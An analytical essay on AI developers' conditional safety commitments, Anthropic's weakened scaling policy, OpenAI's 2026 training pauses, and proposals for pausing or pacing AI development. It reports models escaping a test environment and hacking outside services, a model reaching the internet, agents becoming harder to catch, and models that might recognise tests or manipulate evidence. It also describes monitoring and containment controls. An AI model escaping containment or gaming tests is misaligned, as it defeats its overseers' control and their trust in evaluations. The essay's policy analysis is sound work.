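Many AI developers have said what they will do if their models become dangerous before the safeguards are ready. These promises are usually conditional. The developer names a capability, such as helping someone with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon, and the safeguards that a model with this capability needs. If a model reaches the capability before the safeguards are in place, the developer must stop training or releasing it until they are. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists such conditions for halting development among the features these policies share.

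People who disagree about the danger can agree on a promise like this, because those who expect AI to stay harmless think the promise will never restrict development, while those who expect a catastrophe hope it will stop development in time.

But it only works if testers can tell when a model has reached the capability and when the safeguards are good enough. The safeguards also have to be within reach, because a developer that stops has to wait for as long as they take. Suppose each month of waiting costs a company k in lost sales and lost ground to rivals, and breaking the promise would cost it B in lost trust and trouble with regulators. If it expects to wait R months and cares only about these costs, it will keep its promise when

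R × k < B

If breaking the promise would hurt the company as much as a six-month delay, the company will accept a four-month delay but not a 20-year one. If readiness is receding, R doesn't shrink while the company waits. The company can then stay paused indefinitely, decide that its model hasn't reached the threshold after all, or decide that weaker safeguards will do.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

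Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic described the levels up to ASL-3 in detail and left the higher ones mostly undefined until it knew more. It wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outran its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

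By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy eight times. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes these changes:

| Date | Change | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided leads to more testing, not automatically to stricter safeguards | At the level first set, this ability doesn't call for ASL-3 |
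| March 2025 | No more promise to define the tests for the next level before building models at the current one | Capabilities don't come in neat levels |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | The dangers at this level don't mainly come from employees stealing models |
| February 2026 | Complete rewrite, without the general commitment to pause | One company's pause may not make the world safer |
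| April 2026 | A statement that Anthropic may still consider pausing | Clarification |
| July 2026 | AI-accelerated progress counts only if overall progress speeds up, not if AI merely offsets a slowdown | The threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement |

Some of these changes moved a threshold and others relaxed a safeguard, as one would expect under commercial pressure. But the developers' explanations are reasonable, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer was honestly correcting its policy or doing what was convenient.

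The promise did influence Anthropic when the safeguards were feasible. In May 2025 the company couldn't rule out that its models had reached the ASL-3 threshold, so it switched on the ASL-3 protections, including filters that block questions about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says it developed increasingly accurate filters to comply with the policy, and that the cost was reasonable.

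The February 2026 rewrite went much further than the earlier revisions. It removed Anthropic's public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the old commitment had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Many people still thought the commitment was binding, and the company didn't correct them.

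Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also acted slowly, and the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

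Anthropic said it couldn't measure the thresholds well and might not be able to build the safeguards. It could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose. It also argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had crossed a threshold, since the admission could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

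Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all the competitors at that level can make such an argument. Anthropic will then wait until its own protections are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

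Williams and Freund at first disliked the change, and they still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. But they had already thought the company was unlikely to pause, and they prefer honesty to a promise it wouldn't keep. Their view became more positive mainly because they think the replacements, a public list of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, make Anthropic more transparent. However, Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress, and doesn't have to stop if it misses one.

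### The threshold Anthropic met in November

Less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it had met one of the most serious thresholds in its policy, the one for AI-accelerated progress. In an amended filing for its stock market listing, dated 10 November 2026, the company wrote that this conclusion was "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, says that this model hadn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

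Anthropic considers the threshold met if it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate and automation could plausibly explain much of the increase. This is a demanding test because gains compound. If a normal year brought a ninefold gain from more computing power and better methods, a year at double speed would have to bring an 81-fold gain.

Counting expected progress makes sense, because the research behind a model happens months before its test scores appear. In October Anthropic had warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. Acceleration was hard to judge even when it was measured. In an August report, Anthropic had put it at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated that Anthropic's figures in the private version implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks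 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

Anthropic's policy until February set two thresholds for automated AI research, the higher of which was doubling the pace of progress. At that point, Anthropic would have had to put the required safeguards in place, pause, or use its escape clause. Now it has to pursue a list of plans, which include keeping records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments, and risk reports with outside review.

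Anthropic recommends considerably more for the industry as a whole. At this threshold, it thinks a developer should make a strong case that its models haven't acquired dangerous goals in training, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. The developer should also allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated much of the evidence. These recommendations come close to requiring alignment readiness, and Anthropic says it can't commit to them unilaterally.

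Anthropic met one of its safety targets early. In February, it set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for building an internal system that could find ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on 6 October. This example shows that a safety goal doesn't have to recede, though this one was narrow and had a clear benchmark for completion.

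The determination itself is harder to check. Zinner points out that the filing leaves out the names of the future models and how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, and that METR couldn't publish some of the company's forecasts. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to slow down, while METR was studying the acceleration at his own company.

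### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has also made a conditional commitment, and in 2026 it stopped some of its work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" capability, even if the company has no plans to release it. A model can reach that level in hacking by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

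On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level of capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It did so without waiting for proof that the model had reached that level, which helps with the ambiguity that troubled Anthropic.

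OpenAI had also had a serious accident in July, when its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Astra wasn't involved. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to isolate its research systems more strongly and monitor activity it hadn't covered before. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs.

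OpenAI reported that these measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

A second pause came after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online, and that staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds.

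During the September pause, OpenAI also published guidelines for safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says these arguments usually concern whether to deploy a system. OpenAI wants to apply the idea earlier, by requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. But its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new capabilities bring complications that make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI has also introduced reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

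These pauses are good evidence that a leading developer will sometimes stop at its own expense. But they lasted only 14 and 11 days, and smaller training runs continued during the first. At the recent growth rate of METR's time horizons, even if all progress had stopped for those 25 days, OpenAI's horizon would have been only about 15% shorter than otherwise.

Both pauses also followed containment failures, which engineers could fix by closing network connections and adding monitors. Nobody has a similar list of fixes that would make alignment methods ready. For its largest training run, OpenAI asked for more evidence of alignment but didn't say how much would be enough. Unless a developer says what would end a pause, outsiders can't tell whether it resumed because it had the evidence or because it got tired of waiting.

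### The plan from 2024

*Have we already lost?*, a series of posts from April 2026 by someone who helped write the original case for responsible scaling policies, describes conditional commitments as part of a larger strategy. The plan in 2024, as the author remembers it, was to buy time, mainly through these commitments, then build AI capable enough to speed up research but still weak enough to control, and finally use its work to solve the technical and political problems of superintelligence. The control methods only had to work on models that made researchers perhaps two or three times as productive, not on a superintelligence.

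The plan assumed that halting AI development wasn't yet feasible, but that companies might agree to stop once the danger was clear. It also assumed that people couldn't solve alignment in time without AI, but could describe the problems well enough for AI to work on them. People put the least effort into the final step, turning AI's help into solutions, and many hoped to "wing it". A commenter objected that this was the plan of one circle of researchers, not the whole field.

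By April 2026 the author thought individual companies were unlikely to keep their voluntary commitments. Most other companies had written weaker policies than Anthropic's, and many of these never mentioned withdrawing a model. Anthropic had then weakened its own policy. AI was progressing fast enough that programming might be almost completely automated by 2028, while ambitious research programmes, such as fully understanding a model's inner workings, hadn't produced major results. The US government openly opposed "AI safety", and the author estimated that Anthropic now employed most of the field's talent. The author worried that the field would therefore share any mistakes Anthropic made, including ones caused by its need for profit.

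The author still doesn't think the situation is hopeless. Simple, practical alignment methods had kept working at higher levels of model capability than some people expected. Models were bad at acting covertly, their written reasoning was still fairly honest, and nobody had seen one deliberately sabotage its developer's work. Anthropic had also caught up with its rivals, so it might be able to gain a lead and use some of it to work on safety.

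In 2024 the author's circle saw a lead of many months in the AI race as a distant second choice to voluntary commitments. Anthropic's main remaining promise to delay depends on having such a lead. The technical reasons for hope have also weakened a little since April. OpenAI's models have broken out of a test environment, and the UK AI Security Institute has found that misbehaving agents are getting harder to catch. But neither shows that models have started to pursue hidden long-term goals, which was the author's main concern.

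### Options short of a general pause

The simplest step companies and funders can take without new laws or an international agreement is to move money and people into alignment. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety in August. Such shifts can help even while readiness recedes. Under one of the earlier assumptions about difficulty, if the field grows by 20% a year, the expected wait stays at about 19 years until someone succeeds. At 50% growth, it would stay at about 8.5 years, and the chance of success each year would more than double. No field can grow that fast for long, though, since ten years of it would make the field 58 times larger. And if alignment needs a rare idea, more staff may not find it much sooner.

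The 2024 plan aimed at a lower target, a trustworthy AI assistant. That target can stay fixed, so researchers can get closer to it even while readiness for superintelligence recedes. Developers already have models capable enough for this plan, since Anthropic's staff report larger productivity gains than it called for. But developers don't have a good reason to trust the models' research once people can't check it. Reaching the lower target won't help much unless developers use the assistant to solve the harder problem before they build something more capable.

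A developer can also limit how people use a system that it doesn't fully trust. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public because it could exploit security flaws (mentioned in the last part of *Have we already lost?*). Such limits can work for years without any progress in alignment, as long as they hold. But a company's staff may still use a withheld model to help build the next one, and OpenAI's July accident began inside a test environment. Models that are better at hacking also need stronger containment, so containment can fall behind capability too.

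Building only narrower systems avoids this problem. A model that proves theorems but can't use a computer or pursue goals in the world needs much less alignment than a general agent. If developers built only such models, the amount of alignment required would stop rising, so this option would help most if readiness kept receding. It is also the hardest option for a company to choose alone, because the company would give up the general agents that customers want and a rival could still build them.

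### Failing at an easy problem

Michael Dickens argues that people could fail at alignment even if it is no harder than building the steam engine, one of the easier points on Chris Olah's scale of difficulty. In 1769, the French inventor Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot developed a steam-powered vehicle but left out the brakes, which earlier steam pumps had never needed, and he allegedly drove it into a wall. Dickens asks readers to imagine building that vehicle if any serious mistake would kill them. They would then have no chance to add brakes after a crash, even though adding them is easy.

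In one of his scenarios, a developer aligns a model that is not quite able to kill everyone, then builds a more capable one. The old methods fail on the new model for reasons that minor changes would fix, but the model passes the tests and takes over before anyone makes those changes. This is the first-try argument again, which is less convincing to anyone who expects dangerous behaviour to appear while people can still correct it.

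In Dickens's other scenario, the developer knows how to align a superintelligence but needs time to do it, and rushes ahead because a competitor is close or the developer's chief executive wants power. Dickens puts the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at about 10% even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence. He calls the figure off the cuff, and it depends on how developers behave, which better alignment research can't determine.

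Dickens also thought no leading company had credibly shown that it would do the right thing when the time came. OpenAI's pauses are some evidence against this, because the company made real sacrifices to fix known faults. But the pauses don't show what a company would do if the remaining work took a year and a rival was a month behind.

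## Does a widening gap strengthen the case for a pause?

In an agreed pause, developers would halt the training or deployment of more capable AI together. This appeals because a company that won't stop while a rival is a month behind might stop if the rival had to stop too. The argument for a pause has three premises: AI will become capable enough to take over before anyone is ready to align it, building such a system without being ready could be catastrophic, and more time would help researchers get ready.

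In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) used similar reasoning to argue for slower progress, so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". Most alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey also supported a pause or a dramatic slowdown.

If the expected date of alignment readiness recedes while capability speeds up, dangerous capability is more likely to arrive first, which makes a pause look more necessary. But the receding date also suggests that each year of research achieves little, which makes a pause of any given length look less useful.

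A widening gap also makes a pause hard to end. If developers must pass a test of readiness before the pause ends, and readiness keeps receding, the pause may never end. If the pause instead has a fixed length, it may end with readiness as far away as at the start.

### What ten years would buy

The three forecasts from the earlier discussion of unbiased dates show how large this problem could be. The table gives the chance that ten more years of research would bring readiness, at the normal pace and at half that pace.

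| Forecast | Ready within ten years | At half the pace | Further median wait if ten years at full pace fail | Pause needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, 20-year median | 29% | 16% | 20 years | 66 years |
| Power law with a = 1, 20-year-old problem | 33% | 20% | 30 years | 180 years |
| Normal distribution, seen from 2027 | 41% | 18% | 7 years | 24 years |

These are illustrations, since nobody has measured the hazard rate for alignment or knows which curve it follows. They also treat readiness as all or nothing. On all three assumptions, a ten-year pause would more likely than not end without readiness, and only the normal distribution would then leave a shorter wait than before the pause.

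A pause until readiness would last about 29 years on average under the constant hazard rate and 13 under the normal distribution. Under the power law the average is infinite, because the probability of very long waits shrinks too slowly.

Still, a pause can be worth having if it improves the odds enough, even if alignment probably won't be ready when it ends. Suppose dangerous capability is five years away, and a pause delays it by ten. With the constant hazard rate, the chance of being ready in time rises from 16% to 41%. With the power law it rises from 20% to 43%, and with the normal distribution from 18% to 63%. Even if alignment research runs at half speed during the pause, the chances rise to 29%, 33% and 41%.

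How much the pause adds depends on how hard alignment is. With the same five years, the same ten-year pause and a constant hazard rate, it adds only 3 percentage points if the median wait for readiness is one year, because researchers would almost certainly have finished without it. It adds 38 points if the median is six years, 25 if it is 20, and 6 if it is 100. So a widening gap strengthens the case for a ten-year pause up to a point and then weakens it. Someone who thinks alignment is a century away should either want a much longer pause or expect little from this one.

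### Four proposals

The people calling for a pause or a slowdown want very different things. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. It sets no time limit. The prohibition would end more or less when superintelligence can be built safely, so it could last for generations. But it would cover only superintelligence, and people could keep using and improving weaker AI in the meantime.

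The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, published a much more detailed plan in July 2026. *AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, explains how it would work. The two governments take joint control of the AI chip supply and track down an estimated 98.5% of existing chips. They move these chips to data centres that each side's auditors can inspect, and agree on a ceiling for AI capability that they raise together.

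In the scenario, they keep AI capped at about the level of the best human minds in the mid-2030s. Huge numbers of these systems then work on alignment inside guarded data centres. The group guesses that people could be "very certain" the systems are fully aligned around 2040. People then give AI the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

By the figures above, ten ordinary years of research would probably not be enough, but Plan A depends on far more. Astral Codex Ten predicts tens of billions of researcher-years on alignment, compared with perhaps 10,000 so far. Ten billion would be a million times as much. Under Cotton-Barratt's power law in effort, the chance that alignment was still unsolved would be only 6%, even with the exponent a as low as 0.2. This assumes that a year of AI research is worth a year of human research, which is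 generous if the systems are near-copies with the same blind spots.

Also in July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but left open when anyone should use those tools and for how long.

Dario Amodei's plan calls for the shortest delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants developers to slow down. He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. It would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and he suggests letting the government block training or releases, according to *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint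 of an Axios column. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait, which Amodei calls an experiment and may lengthen.

| Proposal | What stops | Length | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Development of superintelligence | No limit | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
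| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Development above an agreed ceiling | Superintelligence delayed by about ten years | Near-certainty that the AI is aligned |
| *Pacing the Frontier* (open letter) | Nothing yet | Left open | Left open |
| Amodei's plan | Use of a new model to build the next | 60–90 days per model | The time runs out, unless the government steps in |

With a constant hazard rate and a 20-year median, the chance of reaching readiness within 90 days is less than 1%. The wait makes more sense as a way to slow development, because developers would have to observe it with every new model. If each generation takes six months, a 90-day wait would extend that to about nine and slow capability growth by a third. Dangerous capability that was five years away would then arrive in seven and a half. The effect would be smaller if developers kept using older models for research during the wait, but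 testers would still have more time to find out what a new model does before developers use it to build its successor.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports many of the details but thinks even the standard that Anthropic hopes other companies will copy is "woefully inadequate". If he is right, slowing down would only postpone the problem unless researchers used the extra time well.

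### Would researchers be able to use the time?

One objection to a pause is that alignment research needs frontier models. If developers had stopped at GPT-4 in 2023, Jan Leike's team would have been left with a model too weak to help much. Agents couldn't have run the alignment experiments that Anthropic reported in 2026, and researchers would know less about how capable models misbehave.

This is a good argument against pausing too early, but it is less persuasive now that models can do much of the experimental work. A pause on training new models would leave researchers with the current ones, which they are far from understanding. It also wouldn't slow all research equally. One commenter on Plan A says computing power is basically useless for theoretical work like John Wentworth's. The commenter would welcome a world with less computing power, since that would slow the AI companies without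 slowing the theorists.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects moderate progress on safety until AGI exists, because researchers have to guess what it will be like. Once they can study the real system, he expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, until the easy discoveries run out. He advises moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing before deploying it fully, or being "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If he is right, the first year of a well-timed pause could improve safety more than the following nine years would.

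Bostrom's approach is risky if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about takeover, because the real system might be impossible to study safely. OpenAI's July accident began in a test environment, before any deployment. The approach therefore needs either containment that works on a system more capable than any today, or a limit on capability below the level at which containment fails.

### A later jump

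A pause may also increase the danger later. If developers stop training larger models but chips and algorithms keep improving, they could move extremely fast once the pause ends. If the cost of training halved every year, for example, the same budget would buy about 1,000 times as much training after ten years. Developers could then skip several generations of models that they would otherwise have studied. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could do harm.

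The usual reply is to control the ingredients as well as the models, and to lift the restrictions gradually. Plan A would do both by limiting chips, slowing research on algorithms, and raising the ceiling in steps. The same commenter thinks the plan is still too permissive about ideas, because someone could publish an algorithm efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. He wants governments to restrict what researchers may publish or tell one another. One co-author replies that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and the safety cases, though he is open to stricter rules if there is enough political support.

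Another commenter points out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it without the other noticing, and the agreement might collapse. So both openness and secrecy could defeat a long pause, and the danger grows as hardware improves.

### Rivals and governments

A developer that pauses alone falls behind its competitors. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to protect its weights better and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive, because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But a pause that ends then can't last long enough for a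 problem that may need decades.

An agreement among the leading American companies looks less far-fetched than it did a year ago. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another. But statements of support are easy to make, and they don't bind developers elsewhere. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

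Plan A says China might accept an agreement because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position. Rather than rely on trust, the plan assumes China hides as many chips as it can, which it puts at 1.5%, and estimates that a secret project with those chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. This limits how long a pause can safely last, and so does politics. Astral Codex Ten notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, while the main arms treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades. If a pause's exit condition took 66 years to meet, the agreement would probably end first.

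In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, Boaz Barak calls society's lack of preparation perhaps the best argument for a pause. But he doesn't think a pause is feasible, and he isn't confident that governments would use the time wisely. In his experience, it is "hard to overestimate government's capability for inaction".

Events since he wrote that partly support him. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes political inaction in Washington after the companies' appeals in September. But Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and a White House accord on superintelligence has encouraged companies to admit outside evaluators. Barak's objection also applies more to laws and emergency planning than to technical research. Alignment researchers could keep working while governments did nothing, as long as they had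 funding and access to models.

### What waiting costs

Delay could also mean more deaths, because about 170,000 people die every day and an aligned superintelligence might be able to prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for someone with a fatal illness. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if it could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Under those assumptions, launching it raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

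That compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets people wait while research makes the launch safer. Write p₀ for the risk of catastrophe today and r for the rate at which research reduces it. Without superintelligence, people die at a rate m₀ of 1/40 a year, and after a successful launch at a rate m₁ of 1/1,400. If the launch happens after t years, the expected remaining lifespan is

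E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term counts the years people live while waiting. The second counts the years after the launch, multiplied by the chance of surviving the wait and then the launch. The best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If this comes out negative, the best choice is to launch at once. With a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

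| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

When research is very fast, people don't need to wait long, and when it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. Like the ten-year calculation, Bostrom's model therefore implies that a pause helps most when alignment is neither very easy nor nearly hopeless. He also tries versions in which people care less about the distant future, expect a better quality of life after the launch, or dislike gambling with their lives. These versions give different waits, but long waits are still the exception.

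The formula assumes that people never find out whether they are ready. Suppose instead that they would know, and that launching has a 50% risk before readiness and none afterwards. On Bostrom's figures, each person then loses about 16.5 expected years of life by waiting a year, but would gain 700 if they became ready. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as the chance of becoming ready that year is above about 2.4%. If the chance is a constant 3.5% a year, waiting remains worthwhile however long people have already waited. Under the power law with a = 1, the yearly chance drops below 2.4% once the problem is about 42 years old, and people who care only about their own lifespans should then launch.

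Most people would find that conclusion hard to accept, partly because extinction would also prevent all future generations. Bostrom deliberately leaves them out, and he says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom still reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush, and he calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) instead weighs the risk of launching against the risk that some other catastrophe ends humanity first. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 50% and halves every 20 years. Under Bostrom's formula, the best wait is about 6 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 41%. If only humanity's survival counts, and other disasters have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, the best wait is about 83 years, by which time the risk from AI is 2.8%. Two people who agree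 on every forecast could therefore disagree by about 77 years on how long to pause.

### Who would set the pace

Some critics doubt the motives behind the proposals. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Large developers can afford audits and safety departments that would ruin a small competitor, and a slowdown could protect whoever is ahead.

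Sacks would rather rely on product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks also thinks the companies can slow down by themselves without getting anything in return. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability isn't enough on its own. Liability works best for harms that a company can survive and pay for. It does little to deter a company that thinks a catastrophe would bankrupt it or kill everyone.

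Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also distrusts companies that want to set their own pace, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. But Karpf thinks regulation can change what the market rewards, and that the existing race is likely to produce the worst outcomes. So people who suspect Anthropic's motives can as easily favor stronger public control as less regulation.

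A pause could benefit the companies and still be necessary, so their motives don't settle whether it is a good idea. Their motives do matter to its design, because outsiders have good reason to doubt a developer's decision about when its own pause ends. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) argues that the main barrier to action is distrust of both the industry and the safety advocates who come from it.

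### Ending a pause without a full measure of readiness

Nobody can yet define a test for whether alignment is solved that a developer could pass or fail. Bostrom considers rules that would allow AGI once it met a safety standard, and thinks they might be better than a ban in theory but hard to specify. Anthropic's current delay has the same problem on a small scale. The company will extend the delay past January if it isn't satisfied with its progress, but it hasn't said what would satisfy it.

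A workable exit condition could require less than full readiness. According to Ya Libnan, OpenAI's leaders have proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and prove their safeguards before crossing each one. Developers would then need a safety case only for the next step. If the steps are small, evidence from the current model is more likely to apply to the next one, as Garriga-Alonso hopes. That evidence could still stop applying at a point where models learn to hide their aims, so the tests should look for that in particular.

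One such test would use models in which outsiders have planted faults. The auditors wouldn't know which models had faults or what the faults were. If they found the fault in each of 29 faulty models, they could be 95% confident of catching at least 90% of faults of that kind. The set should include sound models too, so that auditors couldn't pass by reporting a fault every time. Unlike an audit score, this test has a clear target that people could agree on before the pause begins. But passing it would be weak evidence that auditors could catch natural faults that are harder to find than the planted ones, and the outsiders would have to keep making harder cases as models improved.

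Bostrom shows how even crude tests could help. In one version of his model, people initially think a system's risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. The chance of failing each test equals the system's risk, so a system with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time. The average risk starts at 50% but falls to about 9% if the system passes three independent tests. Such tests can screen out very dangerous systems, though they can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They also help only if a model can't recognise the tests and behave well just to pass them.

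Negotiators of a pause also have to decide what happens if the evidence never becomes clear. If the pause ends on a set date, developers can wait it out without doing the research. If it continues until they prove their case, it can become permanent by default. Bostrom suggests this could happen even if nobody wanted a permanent ban, since officials might always prefer to delay the launch a little longer.

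One compromise would keep the restriction in place by default but require an independent review, perhaps every two years. The reviewers would check whether the list of unsolved problems was getting shorter and whether researchers had received the money and models they needed. If research had stalled for lack of resources, governments could supply them. If it had stalled despite adequate resources, the reviewers could recommend a different approach, or a different kind of AI, before anyone considered relaxing the restriction.

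The level at which developers stop matters as much as the exit condition. A pause that held AI below the level needed for medical research would become harder to defend with every year of avoidable deaths. A ceiling at the level Plan A proposes might let AI cure many diseases while people waited. In Bostrom's model, a large fall in death rates makes much longer waits worthwhile, at least for people who don't heavily discount the future. In his example, if age-related decline were cut by 90% within five years, waiting another 50 years would carry a lower risk of death than waiting ten years does today. According to Astral Codex Ten, it would then be acceptable for the AI systems to take until 2100 to finish the work on alignment. Such a long wait depends on keeping AI at that level under control throughout.
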